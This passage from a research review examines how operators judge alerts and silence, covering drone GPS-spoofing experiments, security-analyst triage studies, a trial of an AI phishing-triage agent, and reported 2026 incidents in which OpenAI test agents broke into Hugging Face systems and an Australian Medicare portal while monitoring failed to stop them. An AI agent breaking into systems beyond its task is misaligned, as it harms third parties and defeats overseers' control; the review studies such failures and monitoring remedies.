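Whether 78% and 84% are good enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. On average, a participant received eight true alerts and seven false ones. By checking, they kept 5.9 drones on their missions after false alerts, but failed to recall 1.8 drones that were under attack. An operator who recalled a drone at every alert would have made seven needless recalls but missed none of the eight attacks that set off alerts.

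If we ignore the time that checks take, acting on their results is therefore better than obeying every alert only if a missed attack is less than about 3.3 times as bad as a needless recall. In the earlier example, a missed attack was 50 times as bad. If a needless recall counts as 1 unit of harm, the participants' judgements would then cause about 89 units over the 15 alerts, while recalling every drone would cause 7.

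Participants could have missed fewer attacks by recalling drones on weaker evidence. With the same *d′*, catching 95% of attacks would have meant also recalling 45% of the drones that had false alerts, and the total cost would have fallen to about 23 units. But they had little reason to do this, because their score for identifying attacks was the percentage they judged correctly, so missing an attack lowered it as much as recalling a drone that had a false alert.

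Operators' own judgement is more useful when fewer alerts are true. Suppose 16% of alerts are true, as in the earlier example where attacks occur on 1% of occasions. If operators checked as accurately as these participants, an alert they dismissed would have about a 5% chance of being true. Following their judgement would then be better than obeying every alert, as long as a missed attack was less than about 20 times as bad as a needless recall.

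Operators might not stay that accurate, because people who rarely see a true alert may look less carefully or demand stronger evidence. Zhu and colleagues couldn't test this because all their participants received the same mix of alerts.

### Does a faster check mean a better one?

Participants who spent longer on the checks tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.375, p = 0.001). Differences in checking time accounted for about 14% of the variation in accuracy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that early detection was better for the operator and that this challenges the view that taking more time should lead to more correct answers.

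Difficult checks take longer and also produce more mistakes, so the correlation between slower checks and mistakes doesn't show that hurrying operators would make them more accurate. An operator might recognise a star-shaped junction in five seconds, but spend forty seconds comparing two similar grids of streets and still get the answer wrong.

Differences between people could produce the same pattern, since someone who reads maps well will tend to finish sooner and be right more often. The p-value is also consistent with a calculation over all 72 sessions, which would count each person twice and make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

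If anything, operators have a reason to wait, because the gap between the drone's real and reported positions keeps growing. But waiting also lets the attacker take the drone further, so the best time to decide depends on what the drone might reach. Researchers could separate these effects by giving people randomly chosen deadlines for the same checks.

A small follow-up by the same group suggests that time pressure may do harm. In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues showed people an image of a target along with two places a drone might reach under attack. One place came from the shortest route and the other from a route planned to make spoofing easier to spot. People had to pick the place they were less likely to confuse with the target.

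Some participants found the time limit too tight and mostly picked the image at the upper right without inspecting the other one. Their choices showed no significant preference for either route. Those who had enough time more often picked the place from the safer route, as the planners had intended. This is weak evidence because the paper doesn't give the number of participants, and the two groups seem to have had the same time limit but coped with it differently. Still, the result is in the opposite direction to the correlation.

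### Task load and gaming experience

Doubling the number of drones had no significant effect on how accurately participants judged the alerts, but it raised the average damage that drones suffered in hazard areas from 9.6 to 31.4 (p < 0.001). Damage more than tripled while the number of drones only doubled, so participants probably had less attention to spare for each route.

Checking may have held up better than steering because each alert showed which drone to check, so participants didn't have to search all six. The number of alerts also rose less than the number of drones did, going only from six to nine. Extra drones would probably hurt performance more if operators had to find a diverted drone without alerts.

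Checking alerts competed with the intersection counts, since both used the same camera window. Participants who spent longer counting judged fewer alerts correctly (a correlation of −0.275, p = 0.019). But participants who did well at checking were neither better nor worse at counting, and those who spent longer on checks didn't count less accurately. These are correlations too, so slow counters may have found all the visual tasks harder.

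People with more video game experience judged alerts more accurately (p = 0.039). The two who played every day made no mistakes and lost no drones, but two people are too few to say much. Of the 12 participants who lost drones, seven had no gaming experience and five had some. If those seven all came from the 18 participants with little experience, 39% of that group lost a drone, compared with 28% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

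Zhu and colleagues suggest that employers could select operators with relevant experience or provide more training. The experiment gives only modest support for selection and no direct support for training with games. People who are already good at visual search may enjoy games more and play them more often.

### What operators looked at

The 36 participants made 641 location checks, slightly more than one per alert. Elfar and colleagues divided the checks into three groups by the feature used.

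| Feature compared | Share of checks | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Changes in terrain, such as land to sea | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Distinctive buildings | 17.0% | 19.3% |

Road patterns were the most popular feature and had the lowest error rate. The 2018 paper reports a success rate of 86.1% for roads, which implies an error rate of 13.9%, but its figures for the other two features match those used here. Even if all the checks were independent, comparing roads with the other two features combined gives a p-value of about 0.05 with the lower error rate for roads or 0.10 with the higher one.

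The advantage of using roads may also come from the places where participants used them. Participants chose the feature themselves, so they may have used roads when they could see an unusual junction and terrain when nothing better was available. Telling everyone to use roads might not help over a city where every block looks alike.

A feature helps only if it distinguishes the drone's real position from its reported one. Elfar and colleagues asked people to rate how similar 100 pairs of map locations looked, from 1 (very similar) to 5 (very dissimilar), and used the ratings to train a program that predicts how likely an operator is to judge a check correctly. The predicted likelihood is higher when the camera and map show the same place and people tend to find the views similar, or when they show different places and people tend to find the views different. A drone diverted from one grid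 of identical streets to another is therefore hard to catch, even if it is far off course.

The program leaves out workload, the operator's skill and any effect of repeating a check. The group used it to plan routes and to schedule checks without waiting for an alert.

### Two strategies with similar results

In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) studied how operators organised their work over time, using what appears to be the same experiment. They fitted hidden Markov models to the operators' behaviour. These models assume that a person moves between states that nobody can observe directly, that each state makes certain actions more likely, and that the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current one.

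An operator might move from planning routes to inspecting a suspect drone and then deciding what to do. A log would record only their clicks, such as selecting a drone or adding a waypoint. The fitting procedure finds the states, and the chances of moving between them, that best explain the order of those clicks. Researchers then have to interpret each state.

Two strategies for detecting attacks were dominant in the models, and correct detections did not differ significantly between them. This gives no reason to train everyone to use one of them, although an experiment with 36 people could miss a modest difference. The strategies are patterns of behaviour over time and are separate from the choice between roads, terrain and buildings.

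Models like these need enough data to be reliable. In his dissertation, *Development and Comparison of Operator Strategy Models*, Zhu (2021) trained models on different amounts of data from a supervisory-control video game and found that 30 sequences of actions were enough to represent the whole population of players. If each session counts as one sequence, the drone experiment had 72. That is enough for one overall model, but splitting the operators into several groups would leave little data for each.

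### Why the results don't cover missing alerts

Zhu and colleagues designed the experiment so that every attack produced an alert. They acknowledge that people often overlook changes on a screen and become less watchful over time, but they did not study either problem, because the alerts clearly signalled each possible attack.

The 78% success rate therefore measures how often people confirm an attack after an alert has shown them where to look, not how often they would notice one unaided. Someone who assumed there was no attack whenever there was no alert could still have scored 100%. This would have been sensible, since more than 20 seconds without an alert meant that no attack was under way.

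The delay before each true alert gave participants 10 to 20 seconds in which they could have spotted an attack themselves. There were 288 such delays across the experiment. The 2018 paper doesn't report whether anyone acted during them, and a participant busy counting intersections would have had little chance to.

Researchers could use the simulator to test how operators respond when alerts are missing. Duke University says that researchers can set the timing of attacks, make them aggressive or stealthy, and control the warnings that drones raise. They can also add noise or delays to the video, which would better simulate a poor radio link.

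### Aviators, gamers and other multi-drone studies

Stutts's (2020) dissertation, *Human Performance in Cyber-Vulnerable Highly Automated Unmanned Aerial Systems*, compared aviators, gamers and non-gamers who supervised several drones through a common interface. All three groups took significantly longer to respond to cyber events than to other events. Aviators and gamers performed about equally well, and non-gamers performed worse than both.

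The gaming result agrees with the Duke experiment and has the same weakness, because neither study assigned gaming experience at random. Still, aviators and gamers scored similarly, which is relevant to the US Navy because it required operators of its larger drones to train in crewed aircraft. Stutts suggests that his results could inform the debate over that requirement, but they don't settle it, since operators also need skills that a test of responses to faults and attacks may not measure.

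Task load affected the accuracy of responses to cyber events in Stutts's work but not the accuracy of checks in the Duke experiment. In the Duke experiment, Zhu and colleagues changed the number of drones, while Stutts changed how actively people took part in controlling them. The Duke alerts may also have protected accuracy by directing people to the right drone. Stutts calls for more research into how to cue operators when a cyber event occurs, which would help test that explanation.

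Both Duke sessions lasted only 18 minutes, much less than a working shift. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, used a larger sample of 131 people to study how time on task and automation reliability affect people who operate several drones. Their participants did surveillance tasks without cyberattacks, but a similar design could show whether operators check alerts less carefully as a shift goes on. In a more recent spoofing experiment, Durieux and colleagues gave each student pilot a single aircraft, so their results can't show how operators divide their attention when one drone in a group may be under attack.

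## What do security analysts and supervisors of AI agents do with alerts and with silence?

Analysts in a security operations centre protect an organisation's computers and networks by sorting alerts, which they call triage. Detection tools flag suspicious events, such as a login from an unexpected country, and a central system gathers the alerts into a queue. An analyst opens an alert, looks up what else happened on the same machine or account, and either escalates it for further investigation or closes it as harmless.

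Security analysts can usually check the records of an event before acting, whereas drone operators have to decide while the aircraft is flying. Analysts are under pressure mainly because time spent on one alert delays all the others. When there is no alert, a drone operator can still glance at a camera, but an analyst has to search the records to find an attack, which security staff call threat hunting.

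When an analyst wrongly closes a true alert, the people who would have handled it next receive nothing, just as if the detector had missed the attack. Even when the first analyst passes a true alert on, the next team can fail to act on it. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes how this happened at the American retailer Target in 2013. New software detected the attackers' malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alert to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

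### An experiment with two queues

Many security specialists believe that false alerts make analysts worse at their jobs, but few have tested it. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a test at the University of North Carolina Wilmington in autumn 2019, in which 52 volunteers acted as junior analysts. The volunteers came from computing mailing lists, the university's IT security office and two computer security courses.

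Each alert flagged an account that had logged in from two cities, such as Seattle and Moscow, in less time than anyone could travel between them. An alert was true if it pointed to a possible intruder and false if the logins had a harmless explanation, such as a VPN that made the user appear to be somewhere else. The volunteers could consult a guide with typical travel times and rules of thumb. They then escalated the alert, dismissed it or said they didn't know. Nobody told them how reliable the detector was or whether their answers were right.

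One group judged 25 true alerts and 25 false ones, and the other judged 7 true alerts and 43 false ones. The paper's "false alarm rates" of 50% and 86% are the percentages of alerts that were false, not false-alarm rates as defined in signal detection theory.

| | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| True alerts escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
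| Escalated alerts that were true, median | 80% | 33% |
| Escalated alerts that were true, mean | 80% | 42% |
| Correct decisions, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 min | 18.8 min |

Median precision, the share of escalated alerts that were true, fell by 47 percentage points. The mix of alerts, rather than worse judgement, explains most of the drop. The first group escalated about four true alerts for every false one. If those volunteers had escalated true and false alerts at the same rates in the second queue, the ratio would have been 4 × 7/43, or about 0.65 to 1. That is a precision of 39%, close to the second group's mean of 42%.

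The second group doesn't seem to have been more willing to escalate false alerts either, although one volunteer in it reported escalating doubtful alerts so that no threat would go unnoticed. The published averages imply that its members escalated about 23% of false alerts, compared with 28% in the first group. They escalated more false alerts in total, roughly ten each instead of seven, because they had more to judge.

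The effect on detection is less clear. The second group escalated a smaller share of true alerts, by nine points on average, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.098). Each person in that group had only seven true alerts, so a single miss lowered their share by 14 points, and the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real decline. The paper also cites a 2018 experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, in which people got worse at spotting malicious emails when 99% of emails were harmless.

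The second group took about 40% longer, a significant difference. Its members may have seen too few true alerts to learn to recognize them, or false alerts may take longer to judge. Comparing the times for true and false alerts within each group would help separate these explanations, but the paper leaves that for later work.

The volunteers had to answer every alert, had no other task and finished within an hour. The cry-wolf effect is strongest when people are busy or can't check the alerts, so this experiment was poorly suited to producing it. Every event in the queue had set off an alert, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to attacks that the detector missed.

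### What analysts mean by a false alert

Alahmadi and her colleagues surveyed 20 security staff and interviewed 21 people from seven operations centres. One lead analyst estimated that 99% of his centre's alarms were false positives, but said the analysts still had to look at them. The paper takes its title from this estimate, which is not a measurement.

Many of these alerts occur when a rule matches exactly what its author wanted it to find, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for the activity. An incident responder called them "benign triggers". For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java will keep firing at a company that knowingly runs old versions. At another centre, analysts investigated a flood of unusual network traffic and found that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. The Sentinel's alert about the backup operator in the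 2014 flight tests was much the same.

A better rule can remove alerts that match the wrong thing, but a benign trigger goes away only if the detector or the analyst has information about what the organisation is doing. Dismissing benign triggers out of habit is also risky. The incident responder pointed out that the harmless activity can look just like malware, so an analyst who has closed the same alert a hundred times may well close it again when an attacker causes it.

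Interviewees said that analysts at centres paid to monitor other companies' networks passed many doubtful alerts to the customer instead of closing them, because they were afraid to leave anything out. This makes a missed attack less likely to be the analyst's fault, but it leaves the sorting to customers, who may have less time for it.

The survey answers also suggest that analysts notice false alerts more readily than missed attacks. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. Five agreed that their tools often missed attacks, six disagreed and nine were neutral.

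Some analysts look for attacks without waiting for an alert. Eleven of the 20 said they sometimes relied on experience and intuition to detect attacks. One manager treated missing data as a reason to check and described asking customers about a server that had "gone quiet". The sample is small and was recruited through senior managers' contacts, so it is better evidence of what analysts do than of how often they do it.

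### When an AI agent judges the alert first

Security teams increasingly use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to sort alerts, explain them or close them without human review. Such a system can flag a harmless event or close an alert about a real attack. An analyst reviewing its work may catch one of these mistakes more reliably than the other.

The best evidence comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which tested a Microsoft agent that judges whether emails reported by employees are phishing (attempts to trick the recipient into giving something away). Bono randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. A second group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for every email. The other 59 received the emails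 in an order chosen by the agent, with suspected phishing first, but didn't know an agent was involved.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails Bono drew from, so he added some. In each queue, he changed the agent's verdict on one malicious email to "not malicious" and on one harmless email to "malicious", with a plausible explanation for each. He told the second group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which was accurate for the queue. The table compares how often analysts' verdicts matched the agent's when they could see the agent's verdict and when they couldn't.

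| Agent's verdict | Agreed, seeing the verdict | Agreed, without the agent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% | 0.37 |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% | 0.57 |
| Not malicious, correct | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Not malicious, wrong | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

Analysts who saw the agent wrongly clear a malicious email missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working alone. When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, there was no such clear effect. Bono concludes that analysts don't accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking them. They spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than the control group did, which supports his conclusion. But each analyst judged only one harmless email that the agent had called malicious, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the six-point difference is −13 to +25 points. Analysts may therefore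 also defer to wrong "malicious" verdicts, to a degree that this trial was too small to detect.

The ground-vehicle experiment apparently had no group that faced the same attacks without a detector. Bono's experiment did have a control group, which shows that most analysts could recognise the wrongly cleared emails as malicious, and that the agent's verdict led many of them to a different answer. These emails aren't exactly comparable to attacks on which Sentinel stayed silent, because a "not malicious" verdict with a written reason is probably more persuasive than silence.

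At least some of this deference was reasonable. The analysts knew that 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were right, so they had good reason to demand stronger evidence before overruling one. Across the 20 emails that the agent cleared in each queue, analysts who saw its verdicts correctly dismissed about four more harmless emails than the control group and missed 0.29 more malicious ones. Deferring was therefore the better choice unless a missed attack was more than about 14 times as bad as a needless escalation. The trial's pay scheme made it four times as bad, so the analysts' behaviour suited their incentives. With the earlier ratio of 50 to 1, they would have deferred too much.

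The Microsoft product normally closes the emails it judges harmless, so analysts never see them. Bono defends this by saying that analysts tend to agree with those verdicts. But when analysts reviewed such emails in the experiment, they caught 54% of the planted mistakes. If the agent finds 80% of malicious emails, analysts would catch 70% of all attacks by reviewing only the emails it flags, and 81% by also reviewing the rest. The control group caught 79%.

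At the trial's average speed, reading 20 cleared emails takes about 36 minutes and finds roughly half an attack on average, so each additional attack takes over an hour to find. (The paper labels its times per email as seconds, but they add up to the total for the queue only if they are minutes.) Whether the extra review is worthwhile depends on how much harm one successful phishing email could do to the organisation.

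Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. His planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The order of the queue could also have affected the results, since the analysts saw every "malicious" verdict first and then 20 "not malicious" verdicts in a row. The group that got the same order without verdicts could show how much this mattered, but the paper doesn't give that group's error rates for each kind of email.

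### Evidence from logs, surveys and benchmarks

Other recent work offers much less evidence on whether analysts catch a model's mistakes. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a ten-month log of 3,090 questions that 45 analysts put to OpenAI's GPT-4. The most common theme was understanding computer commands, at 31%. The log doesn't show which wrong answers the analysts believed. The survey also covers an earlier Microsoft trial with 149 novices, who were 7% more accurate with an AI assistant. That trial was unblinded, and overall accuracy can improve even when people miss more attacks, if false alerts fall enough.

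*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that researchers built and deployed in a working operations centre. It also summarises a study by Singh and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. In that study, summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors, while those that analysts wrote with a model could be clearer and take less effort. An omission in a summary resembles a missing alert because nothing prompts the reader to look for the missing detail.

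In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), security staff ranked over-reliance on language models as a greater concern than hallucination, the models' tendency to make things up. Earlier research had found analysts mostly worried about false alerts, but these participants worried more about attacks that a trusted model might miss. One wanted models tuned to err towards false positives. Only a minority would let a model decide on its own, yet many were willing to adopt the technology despite their doubts, citing competitive pressure. The paper reports opinions, and it proposes testing junior and senior analysts with and without a model's help.

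Developers may be able to reduce the number of wrongly closed alerts directly. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compares several ways of using a language model for triage and finds that missed attacks were strongly associated with gathering too little evidence. Having the model review its own conclusion from the same evidence could introduce new errors. A system that required stronger evidence before closing an alert missed 3.1% of attacks, down from 40.4%. No analysts took part, so we don't know what share of the remaining errors a person would catch, and complacency could well lower that share.

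### OpenAI's alerts before and after the Hugging Face attack

AI agents are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks on a computer. The people who supervise them face an additional problem, because the agent itself may be the attacker. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report shows what its staff knew at each stage.

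| Date | What reached OpenAI's staff | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert about activity in the research network | Traced it to a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert after an internal service failed | Took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | No alert in OpenAI's account | – |
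| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's public announcement of an attack | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Investigated and stopped the tests |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials that matched those in Hugging Face's own investigation | Informed Hugging Face and began containment |

The two early alerts were true, since agents were misbehaving inside OpenAI's network, but neither led staff to stop the tests for good. On 27 June, responders found that the activity came from a test of hacking skills. They may have treated it as a benign trigger, because such a test is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack, but OpenAI doesn't explain the advice. On 5 July, responders dealt with the compromised service, but the managers in charge of incident response didn't realise how significant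 the messages between agents were. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The silence from 11 to 13 July is harder to classify. OpenAI had monitoring in its research network, but it ran the tests without the automatic reviewer that it uses in its products. In that respect, staff were closer to an operator with no detector than to one whose detector had failed. When OpenAI's researchers later ran the reviewer on records of the attack, it flagged many dangerous actions, so it could have sent an alert at the time. But the response on 27 June is a reason to doubt that one more alert would have been enough.

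Hugging Face discovered the attack independently, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses a language model to pick real threats out of daily security data. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. It then changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attack took place over a weekend, so the earlier signal may have waited for someone to see it, although Hugging Face doesn't say that it did.

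### The Medicare portal

The second case involved a longer silence. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had sent refusals to the agent. There is no sign that those refusals alerted anyone. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese says an investigation will examine why government systems failed to detect the breach.

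OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching the records of past agent activity after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but didn't email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September. The message went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They began checking the claim after the weekend, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

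Of the 88 days between the breach and the shutdown, up to 54 passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. Another 29 passed before it told the agency, and the agency took the remaining five days. A faster detector could have shortened only the first period. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing that the company had waited to tell the agency because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email.

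Kwon told the same hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his claim that this allowed the company to notify the state of New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours. The alarm may well have shortened the delay, but two other changes could have too. OpenAI had decided by then to notify victims before it had all the facts, and its staff were already looking for such incidents.

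Neither case can show how much an alert changes what supervisors do, because nobody observed similar staff facing the same events with different alerts. Hindsight may also make the 27 June decision to let the test continue look worse than it was. Judging it fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff received from cybersecurity tests and how many of those tests turned out to be harmless. If nearly all were harmless, the decision may have been reasonable despite its bad outcome.

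Better records could at least show how often alerts fail to appear. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age. For each incident, the company could publish whether an alert went off at the time, who saw it and what they did. That would give a rough rate of missing alerts among the incidents it has found. The true rate would probably be higher, because later searches are most likely to overlook incidents that set off no alert.

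## Which changes to alerts, displays and training help?

Designers can make alerts easier to judge or help operators decide what it means when no alert appears. They can also prompt or train operators to look for attacks that set off no alert. Researchers have tested most of these changes, but often only with ordinary faults, not cyberattacks.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | How researchers tested it |
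|---|---|---|
| Graded alerts | False alerts | Simulated plant faults, no cyberattack |
| Explained alerts | False alerts and an AI agent's wrong verdicts | Security alerts and phishing emails |
| Stated reliability | False and missing alerts | Simulated threat searches, no cyberattack; phishing emails |
| Detector status display | Missing alerts | No known test with operators |
| Scheduled position checks | Missing alerts | Computer model of a GPS attack; people compared still images |
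| Regular chimes | Inattention on long, quiet missions | Simulated missions, no cyberattack |
| Cyber training | Attacks with or without an alarm | Simulated attacks on an airliner |

### Graded alerts

A graded alert, or likelihood alarm, uses several cut-offs instead of one. If a drone's two position estimates differ slightly, the operator might see a yellow "possible attack" alert, and if they differ a lot, a red "attack" alert. Operators can then doubt the yellow alerts without ignoring the red ones, which should weaken the cry-wolf effect.

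*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) compared detectors that divided their alerts into one, two or three colour-coded levels, according to how likely the alerts were to be true. In a simulated chemical plant, 44 students did subtraction problems while deciding whether to repair containers that a detector had flagged. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty. All three detectors flagged 68 and had the same sensitivity (*d′* = 1.7). The students knew what share of the alerts in each colour was true, but couldn't check individual alerts.

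| Version | Colour | Alerts | Share true | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two levels | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three levels | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with each added level, mainly because they made fewer needless repairs. The number of missed faults did not differ significantly between versions. But the students had only the colour to guide their decisions, so these averages imply about 14 missed faults with one level, 12 with two and 10 with three. With about 15 students per version, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real improvement.

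Students ignored nearly all of the 34 yellow alerts, although about six (18%) were real faults. This made sense because they lost as many points for a needless repair as for a missed fault. If a missed attack were 50 times as bad as a needless recall, intervening would be worthwhile whenever the chance of attack was above 2%, so it would not make sense to ignore alerts with an 18% chance.

Yellow alerts are more useful when operators can check them. In a related experiment, reported in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) gave some participants access to the raw data behind each alert. This improved their decisions with both one-level and graded alerts, but only those with one-level alerts did worse on their other task. Combining graded alerts with the option to check produced the best results. For a drone operator, a yellow alert could be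 a prompt to check the camera.

A single, higher cut-off may work as well as several alert levels. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, found that a higher cut-off led to fewer missed faults overall than a low cut-off or graded alerts, even though the detector itself missed more. The 44-student experiment shows how this can happen. If its detector had sent only the amber and red alerts, 68% of its 34 alerts would have been true and it would have missed about 7 faults. Students who obeyed every alert would have missed only those faults, half as many as the students with one-level alerts missed.

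Unlike a chemical fault, an attacker could learn the cut-off and keep the false offset just below it, which might remove that advantage. Results from other tasks are also mixed. Schuler describes a 1988 experiment in which graded alerts helped only when the participants' other task was hard, and a 2017 radar experiment in which they didn't help people tell enemy submarines from other objects.

### Alerts that show their evidence

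An alert can also show what triggered it, such as a 300-metre gap between two GPS receivers, so that the operator knows what to check. The pilots in Gontar and colleagues' study wanted this kind of detail from the controller's warning. In the 2014 flight tests, an alert that named the backup ground station as the source of the new route would have let the crew dismiss it at once.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four kinds of explanation for an AI system's advice on security alerts. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged four alerts with each kind. One kind was a "what-if" explanation of what would have changed the advice, for example that the alert would have had a lower priority if the sender's address had not been on a list of known threats.

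| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| What-if explanation | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

The confidence bar with an optional reason gave the highest accuracy and took moderate time and effort. Written reasons alone were quick to read, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, didn't test alerts without explanations, so the study can't show that any of the four explanation formats was better than a plain alert. It also doesn't separate cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong.

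The reported statistics look too strong for such a small study. With four alerts per style, one lucky guess changes a participant's score by 25 points. Chance variation would give an *F* of about 3 for these averages, close to the 2.7 needed for significance, but Rajhans reports 18.42. A value that high would require participants' scores to vary much less than chance would suggest.

Explanations can also make a wrong verdict more convincing. The analysts in Bono's phishing trial had a written reason for every verdict and knew how reliable the agent was, yet they often missed malicious emails that it had wrongly cleared. No group saw verdicts without reasons, so the trial can't show whether the reasons made analysts miss more of these emails. Bono estimated that the verdicts and explanations together accounted for only 17% of the gain in malicious emails found per minute, and that the rest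 came from letting analysts skip the emails that the agent had cleared.

Other recent work adds little evidence about experienced staff. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes an assistant that explains intrusion alerts, but 12 of the 13 people who tested it had never used an intrusion detection system. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses simulation to test whether matching confidence signals to the decision at hand improves triage, and describes a planned study with 40 people.

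### Telling operators how reliable the detector is

If operators know how often an alert, or the absence of one, is correct, they can decide when checking is worthwhile. How much this helps depends on which figures they are given.

Schuler reanalysed data from 60 students who used a joystick for a tracking task while searching drone images for threats. A detector helped with the search, and the students could check its advice by switching to the images, which took time away from tracking. One group knew the detector's overall accuracy. Another knew its hit rate and the share of threat-free scenes it classified correctly. The third knew its predictive values (the share of alerts and the share of silences that were correct).

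The figures below come from the second half of the session with the less reliable detector. Its alerts were correct 54% of the time, and when it gave no alert, it was correct 92% of the time.

| Information given | Alerts checked | Silences checked | Average total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 68% | 49% | 265 |
| Hit rate and threat-free scenes classified correctly | 65% | 64% | 256 |
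| Predictive values | 74% | 14% | 278 |

Students who knew the predictive values mostly checked when the detector gave an alert and not when it was silent, which gave them more time for tracking. Those who knew the hit rate may have misunderstood the second figure, the 69% of threat-free scenes that the detector classified correctly. They could easily have taken it to mean that only 69% of the detector's silences were correct.

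In Schuler's later experiment with 78 students, total scores did not differ significantly between those given predictive values and those given no figures. The informed students settled into a strategy sooner, but the others could learn from feedback after every trial. Operators rarely get such feedback about missed attacks, so accurate figures might help them more.

Plain counts may be easier to understand than percentages. Schuler describes a 1998 study in which 48 doctors had to work out how likely a disease was after a positive test. They got 10% of the answers right when given probabilities and 46% when given counts. An attack detector could report that 95 of its last 590 alerts were real.

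Such figures are hard to get for cyberattacks because nobody knows how many attacks the detector has missed. They can also go out of date as soon as attackers change their methods.

### Displays that show what silence means

A detector status display would show whether the detector is running and which attacks it can currently detect. Operators could then give less weight to a lack of alerts when the detector has stopped or can't detect the kind of attack they suspect.

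For the spoofed drone, the display might show that the detector is comparing three GPS receivers but can't detect a false signal that reaches all of them. The operator would then know to check the camera even without an alert. During OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, a similar display could have shown staff that the automatic reviewer wasn't monitoring the agents.

Nobody appears to have tested such a display with operators under attack. The closest evidence is Schuler's finding that when people know how reliable the absence of an alert is, they change how often they check for missed problems. Rajhans recommends that security tools display their blind spots, such as a type of device missing from their training data, but did not test this.

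A badly designed display could make over-reliance worse. A green light labelled "detector running" might discourage checks even if the detector would miss the attack, so the display also needs to list what the detector can't detect. The display could also cause false alerts if the status changes with every brief loss of radio contact. An attacker might forge the status. Regular authenticated messages from the detector would make this harder, unless the attacker had taken over the detector itself.

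### Scheduling checks when there is no alert

Operators can also check for attacks at planned times, whatever the detector reports. In Elfar and colleagues' system, the operator does this during a flight by comparing the camera picture with the map. The system plans a route that puts these checks where the operator is likely to get them right.

Elfar and colleagues model the drone's flight as a game on a grid. The drone moves one square at a time and estimates its own position. The attacker knows the drone's true position and can secretly turn each move by up to 45 degrees, so when the drone registers a move north, it may have gone north-east or north-west. They exclude sharper turns because existing methods can detect them.

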